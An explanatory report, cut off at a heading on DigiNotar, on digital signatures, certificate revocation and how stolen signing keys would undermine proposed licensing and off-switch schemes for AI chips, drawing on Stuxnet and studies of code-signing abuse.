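# Stolen signing keys and what they imply for licensing AI chips

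## Signing keys, roots of trust and revocation

A digital signature is a string of bits, attached to a file or message, that lets a computer check who approved the file and whether anyone has altered it since. Phones and PCs check signatures before starting their operating systems, installing updates and, often, running applications. The signer makes each signature with a secret number, the signing key. A thief who copies that number can sign in the owner's name, and devices will accept the signatures.

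This matters for AI because some governance proposals would make a signature the condition for using an advanced chip. A regulator would sign a license, and a chip without a current license would stop computing. In related proposals, the chip itself signs a statement of its identity, software or location. Some of this technology already exists. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes processors, widely used for AI, that run only firmware (built-in low-level software) that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia also offers attestation services, in which a device produces a signed report about its identity or the software it runs. Licensing adds a difficulty that ordinary software companies do not face, because the owner of an unlicensed chip has the chip in hand and would want a forged license to work. Someone who steals a software company's key must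 still get a malicious program onto an unwilling victim's machine.

### What a signature proves

A signer first generates two mathematically related numbers. The signing key, also called the private key, stays secret, while the public key can be given to anyone. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it, according to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specification for federal agencies.

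In most schemes, the signer first runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short digest. Changing even one character of the file produces a different digest. The signer then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient computes the digest from the file and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the digest.

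In RSA, one of the three methods in the NIST standard, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), where n is the product of two large secret primes, and the private key is (n, d). Leaving aside some padding, the signer raises the digest h to the power d and keeps the remainder after division by n, which gives the signature s = h^d mod n. The checker computes s^e mod n and confirms that the result is h, since the exponents d and e undo each other. To find d from the public key, an attacker would in practice have to factor n, which NIST requires to be at least 2,048 bits long.

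A thief who copies the number d can do the same arithmetic as its owner. With signature methods that use no fresh random number for each signature, the two would produce identical signatures for the same file. Inspecting a signature therefore cannot reveal that it was made with a stolen key. Evidence of the theft has to come from somewhere else, such as a signed program that the company never wrote. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists more than ninety groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have exploited code signing with stolen, bought or fabricated certificates. It says that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because attackers are using the system as it was designed.

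A valid signature also doesn't prove who owns the key. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message with it and claim that the message came from the US president. Certificates address this problem. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. The signer is usually a certification authority, a company or agency that has checked the party's identity. A higher authority may vouch for that authority's own key, and so on up to a root key that the checking device trusts without further proof.

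Nvidia documents this kind of hierarchy for the security chips in its network switches. The company's root certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies the manufacturing facilities, and each facility certifies the devices it provisions. If one facility lost its key, Nvidia could in principle revoke that facility's certificate and keep the rest of the hierarchy in place.

### A chain of trust, from the chip to the application

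Devices use the same idea in secure boot, a start-up check that lets them run only software signed by an approved key. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the early steps for a phone.

1. When the phone powers up, its main processor runs code from the boot ROM, a memory whose contents Apple fixes when the chip is made. The ROM also holds Apple's root public key. The phone has no way to check this code or this key and simply relies on them, which makes them its root of trust.
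2. The ROM code uses the root key to check the signature on the bootloader, the program that prepares the phone to start. If the check fails, the bootloader does not run.
3. The bootloader checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The operating system checks applications. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from NIST and the National Security Agency, describe the usual arrangement for app stores: the store vets an application and signs it with a key under its own control, and the device can be set to install nothing else.

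Other chips keep the root key outside the ROM, in fuses, which are tiny elements that the manufacturer can burn once and never restore. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, the manual for its Jetson modules (small computers for robots and other machines), a fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back. A stored value of 1 can therefore become 3 or 5 but never 4. Because fuse space is scarce, the chip stores only a hash of the public key. The full key arrives with the software, and the chip checks that it matches the hash. A fused key is a public key or its hash written permanently into a chip.

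The Hopper and Blackwell GPUs follow the same pattern. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a small security processor inside the GPU that starts first, from unchangeable ROM. This processor checks the signature on a first piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the main firmware.

Each link checks the next, so a stolen key does more damage the closer it is to the root. A thief with an application developer's key can pass off a malicious program as that developer's work, but the operating system still limits what the program can do. A thief with the key that signs kernels can build a kernel that doesn't check applications, and the phone will then run any application. A thief with the root key can also replace the bootloader and every later check.

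Repair also gets harder closer to the root. A certification authority can revoke a developer's certificate, but there is no higher authority to revoke the root's. If the device's copy of the root public key is in ROM or fuses, no software update can change it, and the owner's only sure remedy may be new hardware. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against permanent roots of trust. But permanence also offers some protection, because an attacker may find a way to replace a root key that the maker can replace. Nvidia's Jetson Thor modules take a middle course. Their fused hash covers sixteen keys, any of which can sign boot software, and the manufacturer can revoke fifteen of them.

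Secure storage partly offsets the danger, because a root key that signs only a handful of certificates in a decade can be kept in a safe. A key that signs every new firmware release has to be more accessible, and the more often a key is needed, the more people and machines can reach it.

### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

Certificates expire, which limits how long a thief can keep making acceptable signatures with a key nobody knows is missing. In *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), the CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and software companies set common standards, cut the maximum life of a publicly trusted code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026.

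Without a timestamp, a program signed in May under a certificate that expired in June would fail its check in July, even if no one had altered it. Signers therefore have an independent timestamp authority add the time and its own signature. The checker then tests whether the certificate was valid at that time, so old releases remain valid after the certificate expires, and even if the key is later stolen.

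Timestamping can also help a thief. If the thief signs and timestamps malware before anyone notices the theft, while the certificate is still good, the signature stays valid even after the certificate expires. Someone has to revoke the certificate, which means telling devices to stop trusting it before its expiry date, and the revocation has to apply from the day of the theft. The owner often does not know that day. If the chosen date is too late, some of the malware stays valid, and if it is too early, the company's own releases stop working on its customers' machines.

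To revoke a certificate, the issuing authority adds it to a revocation list and publishes the list at an address given in the certificate. A computer checking the certificate can download the list or query an online service about that certificate. Revocation works only if the computer receives this information and acts on it. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe*, a 2021 analysis of Windows malware, found that Windows could fail on both counts. Windows required a signature on every driver, a program that runs inside the kernel to operate hardware, but it loaded drivers at start-up, when it had no network connection and could not fetch a list. When the researchers put the right list on the machine and restarted it, Windows still loaded the malicious driver, whose certificate the issuer had revoked years before. The researchers attributed the design to speed and compatibility with old drivers.

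The issuer of one certificate in the Gen Digital analysis revoked it in April 2011. The antivirus company Avast still recorded about 10,500 sightings of files signed with it between roughly 2013 and 2021, with peaks in 2017 and 2020. The tests describe Windows as it was in 2021, but any device that starts without a connection has the same problem, because it can check only for revocations it has already received.

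### Hardware security modules

Expiry and revocation limit the harm after a key is stolen, while a hardware security module (HSM) is meant to prevent the theft. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that generates a key inside itself and never releases it. A computer that needs a signature sends the HSM the digest and gets the signature back.

Many developers used to be able to generate a code-signing key in ordinary software, the manufacturer Thales explains, which left a file that anyone with access could copy. DigiCert's *What Are Code Signing Best Practices?* says that all publicly trusted code-signing certificates have required certified hardware since 1 June 2023. The rule does not cover a chipmaker that signs firmware for its own products under its own root, because no public certificate authority is involved. Such a company may well use hardware security modules (HSMs), but only by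 choice or because its customers demand it.

A hardware security module (HSM) keeps a signing key secret but doesn't check whether what it signs is malicious. An intruder who controls a computer with permission to use the module can have it sign malware repeatedly without ever seeing the key.

### Four ways for signatures to fail

Cooper and colleagues list five threats to a code-signing system, including theft of the key, weak cryptography and the signing of malicious code. Sorting by where the fault lay is more useful for comparing actual incidents, because a fix for one fault may not address another.

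The simplest failure is a copied key. An intruder may copy it from a developer's computer, an employee may steal it, or an attacker may calculate it from the public key because the signer chose a weak cryptographic method. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, since the thief signs elsewhere and leaves no entry in the owner's logs. Good hardware security modules (HSMs) make the first two kinds of theft much harder. Once a key has been stolen, the owner has to replace it and get every device that checks signatures to stop trusting the old one. Cooper and colleagues warn that some systems have only limited means of doing so.

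An attacker can also trick a key's holder into signing the wrong thing, without stealing the key. An intruder may insert malicious code into a product before the company signs it, or an insider may submit such code and no one reviews it closely. Similarly, an impostor may persuade a certification authority to issue a certificate in another company's name. An HSM doesn't prevent these attacks, and the useful precautions are organisational. Cooper and colleagues suggest that two people approve each signature, that the administrators of the signing system not be the people who submit code to it, and that intruders be unable to rewrite its logs. The logs matter because they show what a deceived signer signed, whereas a thief can use a copied key without leaving such a record.

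The software that checks signatures can accept what it should reject even when every key is safe and every signer has behaved properly. It may trust a certificate meant for another purpose, or ignore revocation, as Windows did with drivers. It may also accept an old release with a flaw that the maker has since fixed, because the signature on that release is still genuine. To prevent this, the white paper recommends signing the version number along with the code and having devices install only releases newer than the one they have. Tighter custody of keys would not prevent any of these failures. The maker has to correct the checking software, which it cannot do if that software is in ROM.

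Finally, the key may never have been secret. Engineers sign trial versions of a product with test keys, which they share freely with colleagues and suppliers and which can end up in published sample code. That is harmless as long as no finished product trusts them. Cooper and colleagues want test keys to play no part in checking software on devices in the field, and want them under a different root from the production keys. If a manufacturer ships a device that trusts a test key, anybody with the sample code can sign software for that device. There is no break-in to detect and no date of theft from which to revoke, so even signatures made before the device left the factory don't show that the manufacturer approved the software.

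## How a licensed AI chip would work and which keys it depends on

Making a chip depend on a current license is often called offline licensing. The chip needs no network connection, because the license is a small file that the owner can carry to it on a drive. The idea gained attention in January 2024, when the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both published reports on it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compared these licenses to the ones that unlock commercial software, and described enforcing US export controls on AI chips as their most promising early use. Smugglers were already evading those controls, and a smuggled chip is worth little if nobody will license it.

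*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into a license, a meter and a throttle. The license sets how much work the chip may do, the meter counts the work, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel has sold something similar through its On Demand program, in which customers could buy licenses that switched on extra functions in their server processors. Intel is now discontinuing the program, according to *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* (Tom's Hardware).

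### A license check in firmware

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version of a licensed AI chip step by step. Petrie wanted a design that chipmakers could deploy within a year, ideally as a firmware update to chips they had already sold.

Each license contains the ID of the chip it is for (the device ID), its own ID, and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose cycles as the unit because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. The regulator uses its license key to sign the whole license.

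1. At start-up, secure boot checks that the chipmaker has signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in memory for a license. It checks that the device ID matches the chip, that the license ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is plausible (a negative number would fail), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computing.
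4. If a license passes, the chip stores its ID in secure memory, adds the allowed cycles to its meter, and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. AI chips run at gigahertz speeds, or billions of cycles a second. The license would last 10^15 ÷ 10^9 = 10^6 seconds (11.6 days) at 1 GHz and 5.8 days at 2 GHz. Switching the chip off forfeits any unused cycles.

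At 1 GHz, a million chips running continuously would together use up one such license every second. The regulator would need the license key constantly, so it could not keep the key in a safe as it could a rarely used root key. Larger licenses would need to be issued less often, but they would also let a chip run longer after the regulator had decided to stop it, as would a stockpile of unused licenses.

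The chip also has to record which licenses it has used, in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable, because the owner could restore an old copy. Petrie suggests using fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 licenses, enough for about three years at 1 GHz. Alternatively, the chip could generate a request containing random data and accept only a license issued for that request.

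Older firmware is also a problem, because it is genuinely signed but has no license check. Rollback protection blocks it with a counter in secure memory that records the lowest acceptable firmware version and can only go up. If a chip is already in use, its owner has to install the new firmware and raise the counter. Petrie proposes that the chip use its device key, a secret unique to that chip, to attest that the owner has done both.

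Nvidia's product literature suggests that its H100 chip already has the necessary features, including rollback protection, though Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. He thought the work would probably be simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would not have to tell one kind of computation from another.

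Petrie accepted that the design would be open to physical attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common method, in which the attacker alters the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the instant it checks the signature. Such attacks take skilled work on each machine. Petrie considered it most important to stop attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Stealing a signing key fits that description better than any physical attack, because the thief can make licenses for any number of chips on an ordinary computer and send them by email.

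### Why the firmware key outranks the license key

In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. Only the chipmaker's signature on that firmware stops an owner from replacing the regulator's key with another.

A thief with the chipmaker's firmware key therefore doesn't need the regulator's license key. He can put his own public key into the firmware, sign the modified firmware, and issue himself licenses. More simply, he can delete the license check. A thief with only the license key can issue licenses but can't change the rules the chip uses to check them.

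The scheme is therefore no more secure than the chipmaker's signing system, however well the regulator guards its own key. Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a license, because they have a commercial interest in the decision. His design leaves that decision to the regulator, but a chipmaker could still release firmware that ignored it. An outsider might not even have to steal a signing key, since, as Petrie notes, someone could get a chipmaker employee to add a backdoor or create a modified version of the firmware.

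The arrangement's one advantage is that if someone steals the license key, the regulator can create a new one and the chipmaker can release firmware containing the new public key. But the chip's owner has to install that firmware, and an owner with a supply of forged licenses has good reason not to. Petrie describes the same difficulty with security flaws, in which a chip whose owner stops updating it remains vulnerable indefinitely to any flaw in its current version.

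Petrie and Aarne offer a partial remedy, in which each license specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with. An owner with older firmware would have to update it before using a new license. This would protect against flaws in the old firmware, but not against theft of the license key, because the thief could put an old version number in forged licenses.

### Thousands of security blocks

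In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the license check from firmware into the chip's circuitry. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple function the chip needs. For example, one block might control a switch that routes data packets left or right. If the block had no current license, the switch would stop working and the chip would produce wrong results.

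Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number used once, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a license for that nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation. The block doesn't have to store old licenses, because each license works only for its own nonce.

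The nonces are 128 bits long. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10^25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many licenses in five years, at two per block per day.

The blocks would take up little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, and he estimates that they would occupy about the same share of the die, the silicon that holds the circuits.

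In Petrie's design, someone trying to unlock a chip by physical means would have to defeat most of its blocks, one by one, without damaging the circuits around them. This removes the advantage that attackers usually have over defenders of computer systems, which is that they need to succeed only once.

But this redundancy doesn't protect against theft of the license key. In the main design, all the blocks accept licenses signed with the same key, so a thief who has it can unlock every block, however many there are.

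The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the circuit pattern of each block, in mask ROM. Because the key is public, an attacker who reads it with a microscope learns nothing useful. The blocks also treat everything outside them as untrusted, including the small processor that carries nonces and licenses back and forth. A stolen firmware key would therefore no longer get anyone past the license check, and the license key would become the most valuable key in the scheme.

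Nobody can replace the public key in a finished chip. If someone stole the license key, the blocks in existing chips would go on accepting signatures made with it for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie considered writing the public key into the chip after manufacture, using antifuses (connections that a high voltage closes permanently), but preferred mask ROM because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate errors.

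Nonces reduce the harm from an intruder who can use the license key for a while but cannot copy it, perhaps because it is in a hardware security module (HSM). Under the 2024 design, an intruder with one day's access could sign years of licenses for a list of device IDs. Under the 2025 design, he could sign only for nonces that the blocks had already generated. The authority would still have to cap the allowance in each license, or the intruder could sign a license with an enormous allowance and keep the chip switched on.

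They also greatly increase the number of signatures. If the authority signs each nonce separately, as the paper describes, issuing thirty-six trillion licenses in five years would require about 230,000 signatures a second. The authority could not keep the key offline while signing at that rate, and if several parties had to approve each license, they would have to do so at the same rate.

Petrie also sketches blocks that do not use public keys, in case quantum computers or unknown mathematical attacks break the signature method. In one variant, the block and the authority share a secret 256-bit key. In another, they share 10,000 random bits, and each nonce determines which 50 of them the license must contain. After five years of monthly licenses, plus some extra ones for restarts, an eavesdropper might have seen half the bits. They would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new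 license, which takes roughly 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

If a chip mixed these variants with the standard blocks, a thief would need both the license key and the shared secrets. But the authority would have to keep a copy of the secrets for every such block and consult the copies each time it issued a license. With a thousand of the 10,000-bit blocks on each of a million chips, the copies would take up more than a terabyte.

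### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Both of Petrie's designs only turn a chip on or off. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the computing used for one AI model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data going in or out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets, including the device key it uses to sign reports. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

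The rules are software, so somebody has to be able to change them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The parties might be governments, and a major change could require more signatures than a minor one. This works like a threshold signature, which requires a set number of key holders to act together. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested that several parties jointly sign periodic updates.

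FlexHEG also deals better with owners who refuse updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the owner installs new firmware at a set interval, perhaps every three months. If the parties signed those updates with keys other than the license key, they could replace a stolen license key in the next update, and chips still running the old firmware would stop working within about three months.

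*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, classifies the proposal as one of those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### What each key would give a thief

The designs depend on the following keys and shared secrets.

| Key | Holder | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| License key | The regulator or other licensing authority | Valid licenses for every chip that trusts the key |
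| Firmware key | The chipmaker | In the 2024 design, firmware that skips the license check or trusts a different license key; in the 2025 design, no way past the security blocks |
| Device key | The chip itself | False reports in that chip's name about its firmware, its use of licenses or its location |
| Block secrets (variants of the 2025 design) | The chip and the licensing authority | Licenses for the blocks whose secrets the thief has copied |
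| Update keys (flexHEG) | Several governments or other parties | With k of them, the power to change the rules on every chip; with fewer, nothing |
| Session keys (flexHEG) | Guarantee processors that exchange data | The ability to read or forge data sent by one chip |

A device key is less useful to a thief than the other keys, but it may be easier to steal because the chip's owner has physical access to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attack to extract such a key. Under the 2024 design, an owner who extracted the key could keep the chip on old, unrestricted firmware while another computer used the key to sign reports that the chip had been updated. The owner would have to extract a separate key from each chip, whereas one stolen license key would work for all of them.

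Whoever checks a device's report also needs a trustworthy list of public keys, which the chipmaker would normally keep. The list contains no secrets, but someone who could add a key to it could make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that under an international agreement, each party monitoring production should publish its own list so that others could compare the lists.

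### Permission and shutdown commands

All of these designs stop a chip by withholding permission. A chip's owner could block a shutdown command, a signed message that turns the chip off, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Petrie gives the same reason for the 2025 design, arguing that no signal is guaranteed to reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

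The effect of a stolen key depends on whether chips need a license to run or run until they receive a shutdown command. If they need a license, a thief can forge one to keep chips running against the regulator's wishes. The thief would likely be someone who already has chips, such as a smuggler, and could deliver the forged licenses himself. If chips run until they receive a shutdown command, a thief can turn off other people's chips, which would appeal to a hostile government or an extortionist. He would first have to get the command to those chips, and the easiest to reach would be in data centers that are connected to the internet and whose operators follow the rules.

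A permission scheme can still contain something close to a shutdown command. The 2024 design accepts any license whose ID is higher than the last one used, so a thief who got a forged license with the highest possible ID into someone else's chip could make it reject every genuine license afterwards. In flexHEG, anyone with enough update keys could issue a rule that forbade all computing. FlexHEG does separate one dangerous function, the tamper response, from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

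Permission schemes are also vulnerable to the loss of a key. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the license key, no one could issue licenses and all the chips would eventually stop. Under the 2024 design, each chip would run until it had used up its stored licenses. Meanwhile, the chipmaker could release firmware with a new public key, which honest owners would in this case want to install. Under the 2025 design, the chips would stop when their current allowance ran out, or sooner if the power failed, and could never start again because the old public key is part of the circuit.

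Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the key in several locations. These protect against the key's destruction, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. For lesser interruptions, such as a network failure, he suggests making licenses last for days and, in an emergency, delivering them by satellite or on physical storage devices.

An unlicensed chip could still be allowed to do some computing. In RAND's version, as Ansari reports, it would run at 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues discuss a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some uses, such as work on small clusters or with models that the authorities had approved as safe. This would limit both the damage from a lost key and the power of whoever issues licenses. But it would be hard to make owners install corrections to the baseline rules, so a loophole might never be closed.

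*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests another option, which is to authorize a small, known set of the chip owner's own chips to approve license requests while an outside verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier could not refuse requests, so the owner would not need to steal a key to run his chips. He might still want a copy of a key outside the monitored chips to approve requests without the verifier seeing them.

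### Proposed defenses against key theft

The papers discuss physical attacks on chips far more than stolen keys. Petrie spends two short paragraphs on stolen keys in his 2024 design. He says the regulator must keep its key secure, and he suggests reducing the risk by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds. He says the chipmaker must also protect its firmware key, but he proposes no equivalent safeguard for it, even though that key is more powerful.

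The 2025 paper covers theft of the license key in one row of a table, which lists three countermeasures: a quorum of independent parties who must cooperate to use the key, HSMs with strong physical access controls, and different keys for different batches of chips. All three are sensible, but Petrie works them out in less detail than the transistor counts. He does not discuss how anyone would detect a theft or how existing chips would stop trusting the stolen key.

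A quorum would prevent one careless or corrupt key holder from unlocking every chip. But several holders could then block licenses by refusing to sign or being unavailable. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty approval for AI training. The open questions Ansari lists include key management, how to choose signatories, and what to do when one doesn't respond.

Batch keys would limit the damage from a stolen key to one batch of chips, but they are awkward to store in mask ROM. The pattern that forms the circuit also sets the public key, so every chip made from that pattern has the same key. A manufacturer would have to change part of the pattern for each new batch, or store the key in antifuses and accept the risks that led Petrie to avoid them. The paper does not say how large a batch should be.

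Other proposals cover this even more briefly. To prevent counterfeit licenses, O'Gara and colleagues propose that the license provider sign genuine ones with a private key, but their list of attacks omits theft of that key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a way to pause AI development worldwide, describes license forgery as a major enforcement risk and calls for "secure key management" in response.

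This brevity is understandable in early designs, which were mainly meant to show that a chip could enforce a license at all. But a mistake in key management might be as expensive to correct as a flaw in the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that fixing AI chips with flawed security features could mean replacing millions of them. Under the 2025 design, the theft of a license key that all those chips trusted could have the same result, even if every security block worked perfectly.

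## Stuxnet and DigiNotar

Software companies have withdrawn keys that large numbers of computers relied on, though no regulator has yet had to withdraw a key from a fleet of licensed chips. In July 2010 the certification authority Verisign revoked the certificates of two hardware makers after their signatures turned up on a computer worm called Stuxnet. The revocation caused almost no disruption and did little to stop the worm. In September 2011 browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, after an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates. This worked, but the Dutch government had to ask for more time because its own computers depended on DigiNotar.

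### How Stuxnet's drivers came to be signed

Stuxnet spread between Windows computers, partly on USB drives, looking for machines used to program specific industrial controllers. When it found one, it changed the controllers' code, probably to sabotage the equipment they ran, and hid the change from the operators. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

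The worm installed two drivers, which ran inside the kernel and hid its files. Since Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows had refused unsigned drivers, but 32-bit versions accepted them. The earliest known Stuxnet sample, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. Symantec explains the later signatures as a way to avoid suspicion. *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the antivirus company Kaspersky, says that antivirus programs often trusted signed files automatically and that the signature might have hidden the worm from them for months.

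The attackers signed the drivers on 25 January 2010 with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese maker of computer hardware. Realtek's certificate expired on 12 June, and five days later the antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm. Verisign revoked the certificate on 16 July. The next day, the security company ESET identified a new Stuxnet driver signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese hardware firm. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July, two years before it was due to expire.

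ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reports that JMicron had signed its own drivers with the same certificate, so the attackers must have had access to JMicron's key rather than a certificate issued to an impostor.

Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got either key. Both companies had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan, which led several analysts to suspect that someone had entered the buildings. Symantec included physical theft in its reconstruction of the attack but labeled all of it speculation. *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* (Sean, 2010), a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, says its staff had first suspected that someone broke into Realtek's source code systems over the network. Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* proposes that a program such as Zeus, which stole certificates from the computers it infected, had infected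 both companies, and that the thieves might then have sold the certificates.

The theft may not have been difficult. Gutmann (2010) complained in *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II* that software developers commonly left signing keys unprotected, chose easily guessed passwords, or wrote the passwords into the scripts that built their products. However the attackers got the key, they could sign as Realtek for almost six months before Verisign revoked the certificate, and by then they had a second company's key.

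### Too widely used to revoke

Before Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate, Securelist wrote that recalling the certificate of such a large company wasn't feasible, because an enormous amount of its software would become unusable. Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, explained the problem in more detail a few days after the second revocation.

Realtek had signed vast numbers of genuine drivers with the stolen key. If Windows enforced the revocation, owners of 32-bit computers would see a warning when they installed one of those drivers, and most would click past it. A 64-bit computer would refuse to use the driver. JMicron's certificate worried Gutmann more, because the company makes controllers for disk drives, and a computer that can't load the driver for its disk may not start. He called certificates used for 64-bit drivers "too widely-used to revoke" and wrote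 that he would not have revoked one, because revocation could do far more damage worldwide than the malware.

Computers with Realtek and JMicron hardware kept working after the companies' certificates were revoked. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* said that revocation did not affect drivers the companies had already signed, and that both had received new certificates for future ones. But it also said that Stuxnet's driver would still load, with no warning to the user.

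*Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, found that the revocation of Realtek's certificate took effect from the day the attackers signed the malware. That invalidated the worm's signature, along with the signatures on any harmless files Realtek had signed since then. But Windows didn't apply the revocation to drivers, so it neither disrupted Realtek's customers nor stopped Stuxnet. Gutmann suspected that Verisign had found the decision to revoke easier because so many computers would ignore it. He thought antivirus companies had provided most of the protection by adding the worm to their lists of known malware.

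Securelist was too optimistic in expecting even one benefit from revocation, that the attackers could sign no more malware with the old key. Windows was still ignoring revocation for drivers in 2021, and researchers at Gen Digital found a driver that a developer had signed that May with a certificate revoked ten years earlier. The developer had posted it online with a note saying that the certificate was compromised and expired, and that the driver might help friends who didn't know how to load an unsigned one.

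Windows treated ordinary applications somewhat more strictly. It blocked an application that requested administrator rights if the application's certificate was on a revocation list already stored on the computer. But Windows did not download the list when the application started, and the updates the researchers examined did not include it. Unless the user had obtained the list some other way, Windows showed only its usual warning about an unknown publisher.

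### Revocation in practice

In August 2010 a manager at Symantec described attacks with stolen certificates as quite rare (Prince, 2010, *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns*). Kim and colleagues later tested this with Symantec's records covering 10.9 million computers. To exclude doubtful cases, they counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. They found 189 malicious programs with correctly formed signatures, the oldest signed in 2003. With a threshold of five products, they would have found 1,136.

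The 189 programs were signed with 111 certificates, not all of which had been stolen. The researchers judged that 72 were probably compromised, because each had been used to sign both harmless programs and malware. Certification authorities had issued another 27 to impostors or shell companies. Three belonged to developers whose infected computers inserted malicious code into their products before signing. It was unclear how the remaining nine had come to be used on malware.

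Authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates by the time of the study. They had revoked 80% of the certificates issued to shell companies and 41% of those issued to impostors, but only 15% of the compromised ones. The study doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that revoking a stolen certificate can disable its owner's genuine software, whereas a shell company has no honest customers. Another is that nobody had told the owners. The researchers emailed 23 owners. Eight replied, and five of them had not known that anyone was misusing their certificates. One said that all its developers had access to the machines where it stored its keys.

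Even when authorities revoked a certificate, they often chose the wrong date. In seven of the 27 cases, the revocation applied only from a date after the malware's timestamp, so its signature remained valid. *The Broken Shield*, a follow-up study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found more such errors, as well as revocations that never reached the computers that needed them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, identified 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted authorities that attackers had used to sign malware. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of them, compared with 24.3% in the 2017 study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus products flagged it, and they could not tell whether most of the certificates had been stolen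 or issued to an impostor. They also tested the outcome directly by running Microsoft's own signature checker, with revocation checking included, and 91,346 malware samples still passed.

Some of those certificates can no longer be revoked. A revocation list must be signed, or anyone could publish a false one, and by default Windows expects the signature to come from the intermediate authority that issued the certificate. One large certification authority told the researchers that it could not revoke an abused certificate because the intermediate's own certificate had expired. Its published policy follows a European standard that requires it to destroy the private keys of expired intermediates. Without that key, nobody can sign a revocation that Windows will accept, but signatures on malware timestamped before the expiry remain valid. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and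 found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates, or 39%, met the conditions.

A chip regulator could make the same mistake. If it revoked stolen keys by sending signed messages to chips, it would have to keep the key for signing those messages for as long as any of the chips remained in use, which could be well after it had stopped issuing licenses for them.

### False certificates from DigiNotar

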